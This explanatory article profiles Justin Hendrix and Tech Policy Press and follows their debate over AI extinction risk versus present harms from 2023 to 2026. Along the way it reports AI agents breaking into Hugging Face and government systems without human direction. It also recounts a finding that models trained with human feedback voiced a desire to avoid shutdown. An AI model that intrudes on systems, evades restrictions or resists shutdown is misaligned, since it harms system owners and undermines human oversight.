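# Justin Hendrix and Tech Policy Press on AI governance and existential risk

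## Who is Justin Hendrix, and what is Tech Policy Press?

Justin Hendrix is the chief executive and editor of Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit online publication about technology and democracy that he founded with Bryan Jones in 2020. He also hosts its podcast. Artificial intelligence has since become one of the publication's main subjects, and Hendrix, his contributors and his guests have taken part in a long-running dispute over which AI dangers governments should address first.

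One side of that dispute stresses existential risk (x-risk), the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The other stresses present harms, meaning damage that AI already does or could soon do, such as fraud, disinformation, bias, privacy violations and cyberattacks. Many people worry about both but still disagree about where lawmakers should spend their limited time and who benefits from talk of extinction.

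Much of the argument goes back to two public appeals from 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter (the "pause letter") whose signatories asked AI labs to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Their concerns included propaganda, job losses and losing control of civilization. In May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published the one-sentence "extinction statement": "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with prominent AI scientists. People building the most capable models were now warning of human extinction, and their motives became part of the argument.

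### Hendrix's career

Hendrix came to technology policy from the business side of journalism. He began at The Economist, where he saw firsthand how digital media was changing the news, according to a speaker biography from Digital Content Next, a trade association for online publishers. He stayed for about a dozen years, according to Unfinished, a conference where he spoke. His jobs at The Economist included vice president for business development and innovation. He then spent eight years running NYC Media Lab, which connects New York's universities with media and technology companies. He has a master's degree in technology commercialization from the University of Texas at Austin, according to Just Security, a publication on national security and law associated with New York University (NYU). He sits on Just Security's board of editors and has contributed to its repository of information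 about the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021.

Hendrix developed a course called "Tech, Media and Democracy" with faculty at five New York institutions. By his own account, the work gave him "clarity" about the rest of his career, according to his Digital Content Next biography. The notes to *Peter Pomerantzev on Tech, Media and Democracy*, a Tech Policy Press podcast episode drawn from one of the classes, list the partners as NYU, Cornell Tech, Queens College, The New School and Columbia Journalism School. Graduate students in journalism, computer science, design and related fields hear outside speakers, then build prototypes or carry out investigations together. In *Technology, Media and Democracy*, an early course description, Hendrix told students they would study threats to democracy and try to address them with technical and computational methods.

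He still teaches, as an adjunct professor at NYU's Tandon School of Engineering and a lecturer at Cornell Tech, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI), a technology policy center at Georgetown University. He is one of twenty co-authors of KGI's report on giving researchers and journalists better access to data from online platforms, and he also co-wrote *Safeguarding AI*, a 2023 report on generative AI. None of these biographies mentions research on machine learning. They share a focus on the quality of the information that citizens rely on, which Hendrix had been working on for years before Congress began discussing extinction.

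### From Protego Press to Tech Policy Press

Tech Policy Press grew out of Protego Press, which Hendrix and Jones funded mainly through their own contributions and small donations from individuals. It is legally still the same Texas nonprofit. Intellispect, a site that reproduces nonprofit tax filings, dates the organization to 2019, a year before it launched under its present name. Jones now chairs the board, whose other members are John Borthwick, Renée DiResta, Desmond Patton and Courtney Radsch.

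Hendrix and his colleagues describe their purpose in openly political terms. They want to "advance a pro-democracy movement" in technology and tech policy through independent journalism, expert analysis and public discussion. In its 2023 tax filing, the organization described its mission more drily as advancing dialogue on technical policy issues by running a multimedia platform and live events. The two descriptions are compatible, but only the first implies that the organization favors at least one outcome, even if it leaves the choice of policies to its writers.

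Tech Policy Press has grown quickly for an organization of its size. It published more than 300 pieces by 100 authors in its first year, and more than 500 articles and podcasts in 2023. It had three employees at the end of 2023. By 2026 it had more than 2,000 contributors, according to a description its staff supplied to CPDP, a conference on privacy and data protection.

The current masthead lists Hendrix and six editors under him: managing editor Solana Larsen, deputy editor Ramsha Jahangir, assistant editor Ashley Faler, and contributing editors Dean Jackson, Amber Sinha and Mark Scott. Larsen joined in August 2026. She had edited the Mozilla Foundation's *Internet Health Report* for nearly a decade, and before that she ran the newsroom of Global Voices, which covered blogging, online activism and censorship around the world, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Solana Larsen Named Managing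 Editor of Tech Policy Press*. Jackson was an investigative analyst for the congressional committee on the January 6 attack, and Sinha directed an internet policy research center in India, according to Hendrix, Lennett and Iyer (2025) in *Tech Policy Press Names New Editors and 2025 Reporting Fellows*. Like Hendrix, they worked on the internet and its effects on politics before turning to AI.

### How the publication works

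Tech Policy Press publishes reporting by its staff and fellows alongside articles that outsiders submit. It distinguishes two kinds of submission in its guidance to contributors. An "Analysis" gives context and evidence on a policy debate, a bill or a piece of research. A "Perspective" is an opinion piece that argues what should or should not happen and what can be done about it. Most submissions run between 800 and 1,500 words, and the editors ask for prose that an informed reader without specialist training can follow.

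A typical Perspective appeared six days after the US midterm elections of November 2026, in which many winning candidates had campaigned against data centers and large technology companies. Alice Marwick (2026) argued in *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI* that the winners should give priority to stronger regulators, a comprehensive privacy law and guaranteed access to data for researchers. Tech Policy Press did not adopt this agenda by publishing it, since under its rules all opinions belong to their authors and do not necessarily reflect the views of the publication, its board or its editors. This also applies to Justin Hendrix, whose author page ends with the words "Opinions expressed here are his own." It is therefore usually wrong to attribute a view to Tech Policy Press unless the organization has stated it in its own name, as it has with its mission.

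Tech Policy Press does not pay contributors. They must disclose any affiliation or funding that bears on their subject, or that a reader could reasonably think bears on it, but a conflict of interest does not automatically rule an article out. Disclosure matters more here than at a magazine that pays its writers, because unpaid policy writers usually draw a salary elsewhere, often from a university, a law firm or an advocacy group with a stake in the question. The editors refuse articles written entirely or largely by generative AI. Contributors may use AI tools for research and drafting if they tell the editors, who concede that they cannot always detect undisclosed use.

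Hendrix writes many of the Sunday newsletters, which combine his account of the week's news with short summaries of what the site has published. The podcast carries interviews, including several about AI hype, and recordings of panels he moderates. Tech Policy Press tells donors that their money supports transcripts, policy roundups and trackers. The roundups of US policy come out monthly, and the transcripts include congressional hearings on AI.

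The fellowship program, which began in 2023, is the main exception to the rule on pay. Under the terms in Jahangir's (2026) *Call for Applications*, each 2027 fellow will receive $10,000 for a year of part-time work and must produce at least one piece of reporting or analysis a month. The program has supported 25 fellows from 11 countries so far. Nearly 700 people applied for the nine places in the 2025 cohort. A year later, more than 2,200 applied for ten places, according to *Tech Policy Press Announces 2026 Fellows* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026). *Tech Policy Press Welcomes New Assistant Editor, Tech Reporting Fellow* (Hendrix, 2026) announced a separate reporting fellowship in the United Kingdom, which the publication shares with the news site openDemocracy.

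The choice of fellows gives some idea of the editors' priorities. The ten fellows for 2026 include a lawyer and anthropologist who studies surveillance technology at borders, a reporter on the commercial spyware industry, a Brazilian journalist who has investigated labor violations in the AI industry, and the founder of an Indian digital rights group. Several fellows work on AI, but none of the ten biographies mentions extinction or loss of control as a subject. The biographies are a rough measure because they describe past work, not what the fellows will write next, but they strongly suggest a focus on present harms.

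### Funding and independence

Tech Policy Press lists its funders by year on its website, without amounts.

| Year | Grants and other support |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Omidyar Network (for research on weaknesses in encrypted messaging apps); Knight Foundation; an Emerson Collective fellowship for Hendrix |
| 2023 | Reset.tech |
| 2024 | Reset.tech; MacArthur Foundation; Knight Foundation; Ford Foundation; Silicon Valley Community Foundation; a donation from DuckDuckGo |
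| 2025 | Reset.tech; MacArthur Foundation; Knight Foundation; Ford Foundation; Omidyar Network; a donation from DuckDuckGo |

Most of these are philanthropies with programs on journalism, democracy or the social effects of technology. None of them develops frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The publication does not sell sponsorships to businesses. DuckDuckGo, which is listed as a charitable donor, competes with Google in search, so it has a commercial interest in the power of the largest platforms, which the publication covers regularly.

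The organization's budget is small. In 2023 it took in $500,345, all from contributions and grants, and spent $512,066. Its largest expense was $225,837 for outside services, and Hendrix earned $133,833.

Tech Policy Press says that it "retains full authority over its editorial content," that donor support plays no part in its editorial decisions, and that accepting a grant does not imply endorsement of the donor. It acknowledges that it sometimes publishes people whose employers receive money from the same foundations, which is common in this field, and says it makes those editorial decisions independently too. These are the publication's own assurances, but it names its funders, so readers can look for such overlaps. The list does not include amounts, so readers cannot tell from it how much the publication depends on any one funder.

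### What the mission leads an editor to ask about AI

Tech Policy Press groups its concerns under six headings: concentration of power, the economy, ethics, geopolitics, racism and oppression, and elections. It puts concentration of power first in both its self-description and its guidance to contributors. Neither AI nor existential risk has its own heading. An editor working from this list will tend to treat AI as a new case of older problems, and to ask who controls it, who profits, who gets hurt and who can hold the owners to account.

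One week in September 2026 shows the habit. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling on the industry to slow the pace at which it improves AI models. He promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. He also wanted democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and to seek coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. The next day, Hendrix (2026) titled his article *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?* Someone whose chief fear is extinction would ask instead whether the proposals would slow things down enough. The article quotes at length from David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, who told the labs to slow down if they wished but to stop asking for relief from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". Sacks also disputed the independence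 of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The same day, Hendrix released a podcast of a panel discussion in which Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the industry's power, warned against letting the crisis produce checkbox certification in place of real oversight.

Two weeks later, world leaders and AI executives discussed the technology at the United Nations. Hendrix (2026), in *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*, introduced the week's theme as "Artificial intelligence and the concentration of tech power". He began with the secretary-general, António Guterres, who had warned of power passing from governments to a handful of companies and individuals. He then turned to Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had told the Security Council that humanity could lose control of the future to AI, though this order may reflect diplomatic rank. The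 two warnings show how the publication's first concern, the concentration of power, overlaps with existential risk and how it differs. Both men feared that the public would lose control, Guterres to other people, whom laws and elections can in principle restrain, and Altman to machines.

In the same newsletter, Hendrix linked to an article by two contributors, Jenny Domino and Jen Weedon, who asked what AI was doing to people and their rights "right now", amid the warnings of extinction. By then, the events of 2026 had made present harms and existential risks harder to separate. His September 13 newsletter had opened with reports that Iran and the Houthis were using Anthropic's AI for military purposes, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out another cyberattack. Such an attack is a present harm, and people who fear losing control of AI also see it as an early example of that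 loss.

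## What does Hendrix himself say about extinction risk from AI?

Hendrix made his most detailed argument about extinction risk in June 2023, weeks after the extinction statement appeared. He wrote it with Paul Barrett, deputy director of the Center for Business and Human Rights at NYU's Stern School of Business. In *Safeguarding AI*, Barrett and Hendrix (2023) quote the statement without saying it is wrong, but they argue that governments must learn to regulate the risks "right in front of us" before anyone can deal with threats to humankind's future.

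### The argument of *Safeguarding AI*

Barrett and Hendrix begin with large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots of the time such as ChatGPT. An LLM is trained on huge amounts of text and builds a sentence by predicting which word is likely to come next, and they compare it to a "rocket-fueled autocomplete". They conclude that LLMs are not themselves a "super-intelligence" that could endanger humankind. For support, they quote Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, who allowed that superintelligent AI might be a looming threat but wrote that if it does emerge, "it won't be in the form of a large language model".

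What LLMs do create, in their account, is eight immediate risks:

- Premature release and secrecy: companies put models on the market too early and disclose too little about them, which makes every other risk harder for outsiders to judge.
- Disinformation: NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, gave GPT-4 100 prompts based on false narratives, and the model produced false or misleading claims every time.
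- Cyberattacks: Europol, the European Union's police agency, had warned that criminals who knew little about coding could get malicious code from ChatGPT.
- Fraud: criminals can write scams tailored to each victim.
- Privacy violations: the internet text used for training contains personal information that users may be able to extract.
- Bias and hate speech: models repeat the prejudices in their training data.
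- Hallucination: models make up facts and sources, which is dangerous when people ask them for medical advice.
- Damage to the news business: people who read an AI summary in a search engine may not click through to the news site.

In most of these cases, the problem starts with people misusing a model, trusting it too much or selling it too soon. None of the eight involves a model pursuing a goal nobody gave it.

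Barrett and Hendrix want quick action because of what happened with social media. Facebook, Twitter and YouTube had won great economic and political power by late 2017, when Congress began debating how to restrain them. It then held dozens of hearings over five years but passed no law reining in the industry. Barrett and Hendrix write that generative AI does not deserve the same deference. They argue that rules for today's models would reduce today's harms and serve as a starting point if "much more ominous dangers" arrive.

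Their argument depends mostly on that last claim, which holds better for some of their proposals than for others. A regulator with technical staff would be useful whether the problem was fraud or a model that escaped human control. It is harder to see how a privacy law would help with an escaped model, and they do not explain how.

They ask four things of companies. Companies should disclose their data sources and safety tests, test models mainly in the lab instead of on the public, label AI-made content, and find out why their models behave as they do, a field known as interpretability. Of government they ask five:

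- enforcement of existing criminal, consumer protection, privacy and antitrust law against AI companies;
- a stronger Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, or a new agency for digital industries;
- mandatory disclosure by AI companies;
- a federal privacy law;
- more computing power for public and university researchers.

Barrett and Hendrix write in their interpretability proposal that if designers can't explain why a risky model acts as it does, "the technology should not be unleashed on society". They quote the chief executive of IBM, who said that anyone claiming a large AI model is explainable was not being completely truthful. Taken literally, their condition would have kept every large model of 2023 off the market, whereas the pause letter would have left GPT-4 on sale. But they soften the condition in the same passage by describing tests that companies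 can run on models nobody fully understands.

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI asked senators to regulate his industry, and they responded warmly. Barrett and Hendrix give two reasons for doubting such requests. The leading companies had all said they would keep developing and releasing models with or without regulation, which Barrett and Hendrix attribute to profits. They also describe supporting regulation that is unlikely to pass as an old corporate tactic for deflecting demands for self-restraint. Meta, for example, ran advertisements in favor of regulating social media while its lobbyists opposed specific bills. Barrett and Hendrix concede that the AI executives might be sincere, but tell readers not to be surprised if the support wavers once lawmakers consider real proposals.

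### Existential risk in the 2023 report

People who worry about extinction could accept much of this. In a passage on existential risk, Barrett and Hendrix turn from what LLMs can do to the people who build them. They ask why, if designers can't fully explain how their current models work, anyone should trust them to continue and perhaps come closer to a superintelligent machine "capable of going rogue."

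Barrett and Hendrix take their evidence from inside the industry. Samuel Bowman, an NYU computer scientist then working at Anthropic, had written that developers who build a larger model can be confident it will have new abilities but can't predict which ones. He called this "buying a mystery box". Anthropic's Dario Amodei had told a conference in February 2023 that he might make a model very good at cyberattacks "and not even know that I've made that". He found this exciting and a little scary. Barrett and Hendrix found such talk unsettlingly detached from the consequences.

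Bowman and his colleagues at Anthropic had also found that a common training method, in which people rate a model's answers, sometimes made models express a greater desire to avoid being shut down. Barrett and Hendrix note that the LLMs of 2023 could not resist being shut down, and suggest that the models may have picked up the idea from science fiction. They still find the stated desire troubling, because the models' makers did not know where it came from. They write that it would be "infinitely more troubling" in a future system that could act in the physical world.

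They treat existential risk as a real possibility that is some way off, and as a reason to spend money on research. When the computer scientist Judea Pearl called for a "Manhattan Project" to make machines more trustworthy and interpretable, they agreed that this was urgent, partly because of concern about superintelligence.

### How the argument had fared by 2026

The warnings about misuse have held up well. In 2023 Barrett and Hendrix cited OpenAI's admission that GPT-4 would help people without scientific training find out how to make biological and other weapons. In September 2026 Hendrix linked to news that Anthropic had blocked a possible attempt to do this with its AI. The forecast about cyberattacks also came true, though not quite as they described. They expected criminals and governments to use AI as a tool, but in 2026 AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on computers by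 themselves) also broke into systems without a person directing them.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models, including one not yet released, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an internal evaluation (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI had missed several warning signs in the weeks before.

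This exposes a gap in the 2023 advice. Barrett and Hendrix wanted companies to keep new products in the lab until they had fully tested them and made them safe. They criticized executives who preferred to test "in the wild", and compared AI with new aircraft, which manufacturers do not try out with passengers on board. The comparison assumes that a test harms nobody outside the building. Testing a model before selling it is still better than testing it afterwards, but someone also has to make sure the test itself is safe.

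MacCarthy and Beier (2026) argue in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that rules that apply only at release come too late, because the summer's incidents happened during research, development and testing. Mark MacCarthy had earlier proposed a digital agency, and Barrett and Hendrix adapted his proposal in 2023 by adding general-purpose AI to the industries it would oversee. Their report also included one idea that applied during development. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, had proposed licenses for the most capable models, with a duty to notify the government "when you start testing". Barrett and Hendrix quoted this among the industry statements they thought readers should doubt, although they agreed that a regulator could oversee LLMs.

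The reassurance they took from Newport has held up less well. His point was about superintelligence, and the attack on Hugging Face does not show that an LLM can become superintelligent. But he offered it as good news for people who feared that ChatGPT was a few improvements away from HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Three years later, systems built on LLMs were attacking other companies' computers without orders, and they needed neither superintelligence nor a body to do so. Barrett and Hendrix had worried most about AI that could act in the physical world, but access to a computer network was enough to do damage.

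Others read the events differently. Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that the real lesson of the breach is how self-serving hype steers regulators toward the wrong fixes, not that AI went rogue. Ortutay (2026) reports in *A timeline of developments in AI safety* that many of the industry's critics blame security lapses at the companies. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport keeps his view of superintelligence but attributes the harm to "reckless experiments" by labs pursuing it. He now wants outside intervention because he doubts that the labs can reform themselves.

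These readings fit the strongest part of the 2023 report, Barrett and Hendrix's distrust of designers who do not understand what they have made. A lab that misses repeated signs of trouble is a fair example of what they had in mind. The readings give less support to the claim that LLMs posed only familiar kinds of risk. Careless security explains how the agents got out, but they also had to be capable of the attack.

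### AI and the 2024 elections

Eight months after *Safeguarding AI*, Hendrix and Barrett again weighed how much attention to give a new AI danger relative to an older one. In *Digital Risks to the 2024 Elections*, Barrett, Hendrix and Richard-Carvajal (2024) listed generative AI among seven risks, but they considered the leading threat to be the distribution of "false, hateful, and violent content via social media platforms".

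Their case rests on cutbacks at the platforms. Elon Musk had fired about 80% of the staff at X, formerly Twitter, by spring 2023, and the company's elections team shrank drastically. Meta had cut its elections team from more than 300 people to 60. The other risks were Donald Trump's influence on political debate, threats against election workers, efforts to suppress votes, attacks on misinformation researchers, and interference by China, Russia and Iran.

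Barrett and colleagues present both sides of the debate over AI's effect on politics. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, said in 2023 that there was not one convincing case of a deepfake (a realistic fake image, video or recording) making any difference in politics. Hany Farid, who studies manipulated media at Berkeley, told them that skeptics were looking at "where we are today, not where we are going". Barrett and colleagues leaned toward Farid's view, since no US national election had taken place since ChatGPT's release and the incentive to misuse AI would be far greater in 2024. They also feared a slower kind of damage, pointing out that Trump had already dismissed real footage of his own gaffes as AI fakes.

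The wave of deceptive deepfakes never really came, as Michigan Public (2024) reported that December. The best-known American case was an automated phone call in a copy of Joe Biden's voice, commissioned by a Democratic consultant who said he wanted to raise the alarm about AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case in a database of AI use in the year's elections worldwide. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases, and estimated that someone could have made content similar to the other 39 without AI for a few hundred dollars at most. They also cite a count of known misinformation about the US election in which "cheap fakes", made with ordinary editing or actors, outnumbered AI-made content seven to one. Simon and Altay, in *Don’t Panic (Yet)*, likewise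 conclude that older sources of influence overshadowed AI in 2024.

The evidence supports treating AI-made content as a smaller problem than distribution, which Kapoor and Narayanan call the bottleneck for influence campaigns. It does not show that the platforms' retreat did as much damage as Barrett and colleagues feared. Kapoor and Narayanan stress that people look for false stories that suit what they already believe, and better moderation would not change that. They also acknowledge that the database may miss many cases.

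Hendrix and his co-authors did better here than with the nature of LLMs in 2023, plausibly because deepfakes make an old trick easier, and what already limited the trick still limits it. An agent that breaks into computers by itself is a new actor, and experience with social media is less of a guide to what it will do.

### Hendrix's writing in 2026

Hendrix often wrote about AI safety in the autumn of 2026, but mostly to report what others were saying. His own opinions appear in a headline, a phrase or the choice of a quotation.

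The September 13 newsletter on Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, is the most revealing. Hendrix reports Amodei's proposals accurately, including that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. He then quotes David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, at greater length than he quotes Amodei. Sacks accused the labs of wanting a cartel and denied that their motive for slowing down was purely altruistic. He said they face lawsuits if their products enable a serious cyberattack, and that customers want predictable models anyway. Hendrix neither endorses nor rebuts Sacks's claims.

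Sacks's suspicion closely resembles what Hendrix and Barrett wrote in 2023, when they asked what motivated the companies and answered "profits". But Sacks thinks product liability and the market already give companies enough reason to be careful, while Barrett and Hendrix wanted a federal regulator. Hendrix does not himself answer the question in the newsletter's title, which is who sets the pace, but he reports that President Trump was unconcerned about AI risks, that Congress was unlikely to pass anything before the midterm elections, and that House Speaker Mike Johnson thought safety was the companies' job.

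Hendrix writes in his own voice in two passages. In the first, he says the week appeared to many to be a crisis, as "the destabilizing effects of releasing these products into the world without constraints" became apparent. He still sees the danger as coming from the release of products, as he did in 2023, although the attack on Hugging Face had come out of an internal test. In the second, he describes people inside the AI companies, where talk of "doomsday" was most pronounced, as "expressing their vivid imaginations about what might happen next". That sounds skeptical, even a little mocking, but he does not argue that they are wrong.

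Hendrix offers even less opinion in the September 27 newsletter on the United Nations. He quotes Altman's warning about losing control of the future without comment, and gives similar space to leaders with other concerns. Trump rejected any "globalist scheme of control" for AI, Emmanuel Macron of France proposed that independent countries build a shared open-source model, and Nigeria's vice president refused to surrender his country's technological future to "paranoia". Hendrix also reports that Trump and President Xi Jinping of China had agreed to keep talking about AI and to open a channel to discuss serious security incidents.

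*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026), published on October 13, compares five national polls in which 55% to 77% of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop.

| Poll (2026) | Sample | Answer counted | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 24–27 | 1,202 adults | Stop or slow down until safety can be evaluated | 77% | not published | not published |
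| Economist/YouGov, October 2–5 | 1,381 registered voters | Advancing too quickly | 71% | 82% | 59% |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 2,140 adults | Developing too fast | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| Fox News, January 23–26 | 1,005 registered voters | Use of AI moving too quickly | 59% | 64% | 54% |
| CBS News/YouGov, September 16–18 | 2,051 adults | Stop or slow down development | 55% | 68% | 41% |

Hendrix points out that each pollster worded the question differently, and the wording probably explains part of the spread. Quinnipiac gave respondents a reason to slow down, the need to evaluate safety, and got the highest figure. CBS asked only what companies should do about the speed of research and development, and got the lowest. Hendrix describes all the results as shares of American adults, although two of the pollsters sampled registered voters. He also introduces the polls with the year's cyberattacks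 by AI agents, but in Fox's January interviews, months before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, a majority already thought AI was moving too quickly.

None of the five questions mentions extinction. A person might want AI to slow down because of jobs, scams, data centers or fear of losing control, and the figures don't show which. Hendrix does not claim that they do. He says most Americans want more caution than the Trump administration does, which the polls support, but he does not say whether those Americans are right.

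It is therefore hard to tell whether his view of extinction risk has changed since 2023. He doesn't estimate how likely extinction is in any of the three articles, and he neither repeats nor withdraws the claim that LLMs are no threat to humankind. He still distrusts executives who ask for rules, and he still asks who holds power. The clearest change is in his subject matter. In 2023 he and Barrett discussed loss of control as something for a later generation of machines, but in October 2026 he opened an article with AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that had intruded on other organizations' systems. His podcast interviews add mostly his guests' opinions. Barrett has been much blunter, calling the executives' apocalyptic talk a "misdirection play" in *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (2026), but he wrote that article alone.

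## What do Tech Policy Press contributors and guests say about extinction risk, and who disagrees?

Contributors and guests have made four arguments about extinction talk in Tech Policy Press since 2023, including Barrett's charge of misdirection. Critics have said that fear helps companies sell AI, that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, and that the fear comes from an ideology. They have also called the race with China a false reason to hurry, a criticism of people who want to press on despite the warnings. Other contributors accept much of the warnings and disagree mainly about what to do.

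### Fear as a sales pitch

A month after the pause letter, Hendrix (2023) interviewed Brian Merchant, then technology columnist at the Los Angeles Times, for *Is OpenAI Cultivating Fear to Sell AI?* Merchant had noticed that Sam Altman was telling the public he was a little scared of OpenAI's technology while offering it to anyone who would pay, including Microsoft in a $10 billion deal.

Merchant thought fear attracted both members of the public who want to try something that might change the world, perhaps especially if it could be dangerous, and managers who worry that their competitors will automate first. Those managers buy the software whether or not they know it works. He had seen the same pattern in earlier automation booms, including one that led Congress to hold hearings more than fifty years ago. He also thought fear made OpenAI's executives look like experts instead of salespeople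 and gave them a reason for secrecy. Merchant said GPT-4 was supposedly too dangerous for outsiders to inspect, even though anyone could use it for about $20 a month.

He did not claim to know that anyone had planned this, but he thought the executives must at least have noticed that each apocalyptic statement brought them more news coverage.

Hendrix was sympathetic, calling the companies' message "essentially double speak" and suggesting that warnings might help OpenAI raise money, since it could say it needed capital to build AI safely. He described himself and Merchant as "a couple of skeptics", but then argued the other side. He said OpenAI had perhaps been more open about the possible downsides of its products than any other startup, and had published papers with academics on disinformation and jobs. Social media executives, he said, had needed some two decades and a lot of subpoenas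 to do as much. Merchant gave the company some credit, but he asked why it had made its most alarming claims just as it stood to make the most money, and why a for-profit company had to build something so dangerous at all.

In his September 2026 article, Barrett takes up Merchant's idea of "doom marketing" and argues that when chief executives ask for national or even global rules, which are hard to get, they obscure the stricter tests they could impose on themselves right away. Barrett writes that if Amodei believes the industry must slow down, he should slow the pace at which his own company builds, tests and releases its products. David Sacks made the same demand that week when he told the labs to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", as Hendrix reported.

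However, many of the people who warn of extinction have nothing to sell. Brauner and Chan (2023), who helped write the extinction statement and gather signatures, responded in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* to the suggestion that it was an industry ploy. They pointed out that most of the signatories were academics who did not work for AI companies. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic that month and wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Merchant's theory could be extended to such people. He said in 2023 that Elon Musk's demand to stop AI only fed the publicity. But if every warning counts as marketing, the theory can't help anyone tell a true warning from a false one.

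Barrett's advice that a company should slow itself down faces a different objection. MacCarthy and Beier describe the industry as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by competing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both held back. A company that slows down alone "might suffer a permanent and decisive loss" to a rival, so every company presses ahead.

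Altman had promised to match Amodei's commitments, while Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay without making similar ones. On September 25, the day Politico reported that OpenAI's agents had got into US government websites, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Three days later it announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. That decision is hard to explain as marketing, because a company that withholds a finished product gives up sales, at least for a while. The pause also supports Barrett's claim that a company can act without waiting for a treaty. But the episode is too short to show what a company loses by slowing down while its rivals carry on.

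Barrett could have argued that a company that slows down on its own avoids accusations of collusion. Lau and colleagues report that four paying subscribers to AI chatbots sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI that month, alleging that the companies had broken antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown.

### Attention to present harms

A week after the extinction statement appeared, Tech Policy Press ran a response by Jenna Burrell, director of research at Data & Society, an institute that studies the social effects of technology. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future*, Burrell (2023) wrote that the statement seemed "intent on drowning out other priorities", such as racial bias in facial recognition, privacy violations and the exploitation of workers who help build AI. She mentioned the pause letter only briefly, as a similar but wordier appeal.

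Burrell borrowed the idea of the "proximate future" from Paul Dourish and Genevieve Bell, who had written about technologists' habit of describing a future that is always about to arrive. She argued that such a future creates urgency and that nobody can disprove it because it hasn't happened yet. She also pointed out that Altman signed the statement soon after suggesting that the European Union's planned AI law, which dealt with matters such as copyright, privacy and policing, might force OpenAI out of Europe.

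She recalled Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Musk's promises about self-driving cars, which show that such forecasts can fail publicly. Events have also given a little support to people worried about loss of control. They expected AI systems to pursue goals that their makers had not intended and to get around restrictions, and OpenAI's agents did both in July 2026. That falls far short of extinction, but it shows that parts of their fear can be tested against evidence.

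In *Your Guides Through the Hellscape of AI Hype*, Hendrix (2023) interviewed two prominent critics of AI hype, meaning exaggerated claims, hopeful or fearful, about what AI can do. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna was director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute. Bender said that managers were using AI to displace and weaken workers, and that this got too little scrutiny because "everyone's looking at the shiny new toy". Hanna gave the example of an eating disorders hotline whose staff unionized and then lost their jobs to a chatbot that failed to give good advice.

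The two women were discussing hype in general and did not mention extinction. They addressed it directly the next month in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, where they listed wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography as the real threat, "and not the imagined potential to wipe out humanity". Jenny Domino, a doctoral candidate at Harvard Law School, and Jen Weedon, a lecturer at Columbia University, returned to the subject in Tech Policy Press in September 2026, asking the question about people's rights that Hendrix quoted in his newsletter on the United Nations.

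The claim that present harms matter more is a judgment about values and probabilities, but researchers can test whether talk of extinction makes people care less about those harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They registered their plans beforehand, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results later. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits.

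Participants were much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. Reading about catastrophe made them more worried about it but no less worried about present harms, which suggests that attention to one does not come at the expense of the other.

The experiments are strong evidence against the claim about ordinary readers, but weaker evidence about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they leave open how extinction talk affects political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. A congressional committee has limited time for hearings, so it can't attend to two concerns at once as easily as a person can. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, considers this wider version of the claim and finds it "largely unsupported", since attention to immediate concerns has held steady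 or grown alongside discussion of extinction.

More recent evidence comes from California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed 13 bills on children's safety online and a law against leaving decisions to fire workers to AI alone, according to Lau and colleagues. He signed them in September 2026, while Coxon's warning was all over the news. Legislators had drafted the bills before Coxon resigned, so this shows only that the alarm did not stop them from becoming law. Meanwhile, Republican senators blocked attempts to speed two AI safety bills through Congress, and the people worried about catastrophe had not won a federal law despite getting a great deal of attention.

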